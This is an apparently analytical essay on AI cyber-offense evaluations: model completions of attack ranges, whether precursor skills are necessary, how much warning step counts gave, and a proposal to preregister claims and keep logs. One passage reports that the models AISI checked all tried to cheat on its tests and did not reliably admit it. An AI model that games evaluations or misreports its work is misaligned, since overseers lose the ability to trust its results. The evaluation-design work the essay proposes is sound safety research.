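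The true share is probably closer to the first figure, because models this capable pass nearly every narrow test. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), even the weaker Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 took under an hour to solve each of the capture-the-flag challenges that people with 2025 chatbots had struggled with. Any claim that completing a range requires the ability to solve these challenges would therefore face the problem of trivial necessity.

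The evidence about "Cooling Tower" is even weaker because it comes from one model. That model could also complete "The Last Ones", and every model that completed only one of the two ranges completed "The Last Ones". We would expect this pattern if "The Last Ones" tested something "Cooling Tower" requires, but also if "Cooling Tower" were simply harder. Even if only half of equally capable models could complete "The Last Ones", one success would favor the first explanation by a factor of only 2.

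Kimi K3 could add more evidence than another leading model would. It finished the range only once and is weaker elsewhere, so there was a real chance that it would lack a given precursor. Suppose that, if a precursor is unnecessary, 95% of the strongest models would still have it, but only half of models like Kimi K3 would. A success by a strong model that has the precursor then multiplies the odds that the precursor is necessary by about 1.05, while a success by a model like Kimi K3 that has it doubles them. The joint assessment has no results for Kimi K3 on the six long tasks. A failure there could have refuted the claim, whereas the results from the first two families are only consistent with it.

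### How much warning the step counts gave

Even if a precursor isn't necessary, a developer might be able to use a rising score on it as a warning that a model is close to completing the task. The steps of the range itself should work well for this, since they are part of the same task.

GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Opus 4.6 reached step 16 in February 2026. At that rate of five steps every three months, the average would have reached step 32 towards the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview finished the range in April. An evaluator who raised the alarm at step 16 would have had about two months' warning, and one who raised it at step 11 would have had about five months'.

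The forecast fails partly because it predicts the average number of steps, while a completion needs only one run that reaches all 32. Mythos Preview averaged only 22 steps when it first succeeded. Outside its three completed runs, it averaged about 18, barely further than Opus 4.6. Kimi K3's nine failed runs averaged about 15. A developer whose model averages 16 steps therefore can't be confident that it will never finish. If Opus 4.6 had a true success rate of 10%, there would still be a 35% chance of seeing no completions in ten attempts.

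The public had less warning than the evaluators, because AISI published its first results for seven models on the two ranges in March 2026, only weeks before the first completion. "Cooling Tower" was completed about a month later. AISI notes that this jump came from a later version of an existing model, with no new release. A developer who retests only at each release could have missed the change.

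Narrow tasks gave the earliest warning, since a model first completed an expert-level task about a year before one completed the range. But a developer who saw that result in April 2025 could not have known whether a full attack was three months or three years away.

### Completions since May

By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released closed-weight models had also completed "The Last Ones", and the best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in July, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. No headline on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 announced a first completion of any successor range, though a developer may have reported one elsewhere.

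CyScenarioBench provides another set of first successes. According to Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro scored zero on this test in November 2025, which put it in the upper left cell of the four-cell table. Mythos Preview later scored 29.2% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had succeeded at least once on nine of ten scenarios. Models with strong narrow skills therefore did later complete full scenarios, but because of trivial necessity, this is poor evidence that they needed those skills.

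Irregular's other main test, FrontierCyber, shows that an order predicted in advance can fail to appear. Models try to attack real software and hardware in 226 challenges, which Irregular grouped by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. The small differences could be luck, but the difficulty labels were almost useless for predicting what GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. A developer who had concluded from its 14% on easy challenges that it could not solve hard ones would have been wrong.

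Neither model solved any challenge in the top group, Elite, and the right-hand column is still empty for that group. Irregular notes that GPT-6 Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

### What the ranges leave out

On the ranges, the agent starts with access to a small network that nobody is defending, and it isn't penalized for setting off a security alert. CAISI adds that "The Last Ones" contains an intentional attack path, so a model that searches well enough is bound to find a way through, whereas a real network might have no such path.

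These differences affect the order of abilities as well as the difficulty. Evasion may be essential on a network where staff would notice an intruder and shut them out, even if it is irrelevant on an undefended range. A developer whose model is poor at evasion could therefore still make an inability argument about defended networks, and a model completing "The Last Ones" would not be evidence against it. The same applies to the skills used to get into a network. A real network may also offer routes that a range with about 20 machines lacks, so an ability that every successful model needed on the range might be unnecessary in a real attack.

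AISI is building ranges with active defences, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests in which defenders can detect an attack and respond. The first completion of such a test would be closer to the threat task, though still a simulation of it.

### Making the next first success a better test

Evaluators could learn much more from that completion if they prepared for it. The hold-out procedure has to hide results that people may already know, but for a range that no model has completed, there is nothing to hide. Evaluators can simply write down their precursor claims and lodge them with someone independent. An entry for a defended range might read as follows:

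- **Claim:** no model will complete the range unless it can write a working exploit for a known flaw in server software.
- **Test:** ten new exercises, with 20 runs of each and 100 million tokens per run.
- **Mark:** a model has the ability if it solves at least three exercises at least once.
- **Refutation:** a model completes the range, scores below the mark, and scores below it again on a second set of exercises after fine-tuning.
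- **Comparison:** the share of equally capable models that reach the mark without completing the range.

The second set of exercises matters more as the number of registered claims grows. If evaluators register ten true claims and each test has a 10% chance of failing a model that has the ability, the first successful model has a 65% chance of appearing to refute at least one of them. If a refutation requires two independent failures, the chance falls to just under 10%. As in a hold-out test, evaluators should also include an ability that nobody thinks is necessary, such as writing limericks.

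Registration is of little use without item-level results, meaning the outcome of every run on every task. These results are needed for models that fail the range as well as those that complete it, because the models that fail are the comparison group. Item-level results would also have shown whether there were expert-level tasks that Mythos Preview never solved. A checkpoint only weeks newer can behave differently, so the developer should keep a copy of the first version that succeeds and run the registered tests on it.

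Evaluators also need a log of the route that each successful run took. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that another model had left in the target system. On a range, the second model would appear to have completed the task without doing the early steps. AISI has routinely allowed internet access in its cyber tests, so a model might also get help from outside the range. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Evaluators should therefore take the log from the machines and the network rather than rely on the model's own account. In October, AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their reading of it against the transcript.

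The prerequisite ordering is about what a model could have done, so a log of what it did is not enough to test it. Suppose the first model to complete the defended range logs in with a stolen password and never writes an exploit. The evaluators would give it the registered exploit exercises. If it passes, the result is consistent with the claim, and they could remove the password and run the model again to see whether it writes an exploit instead. If it fails both sets of exercises, the claim is false for that range, and a developer who has been using the same exercises to clear other models needs to stop using them for that purpose.
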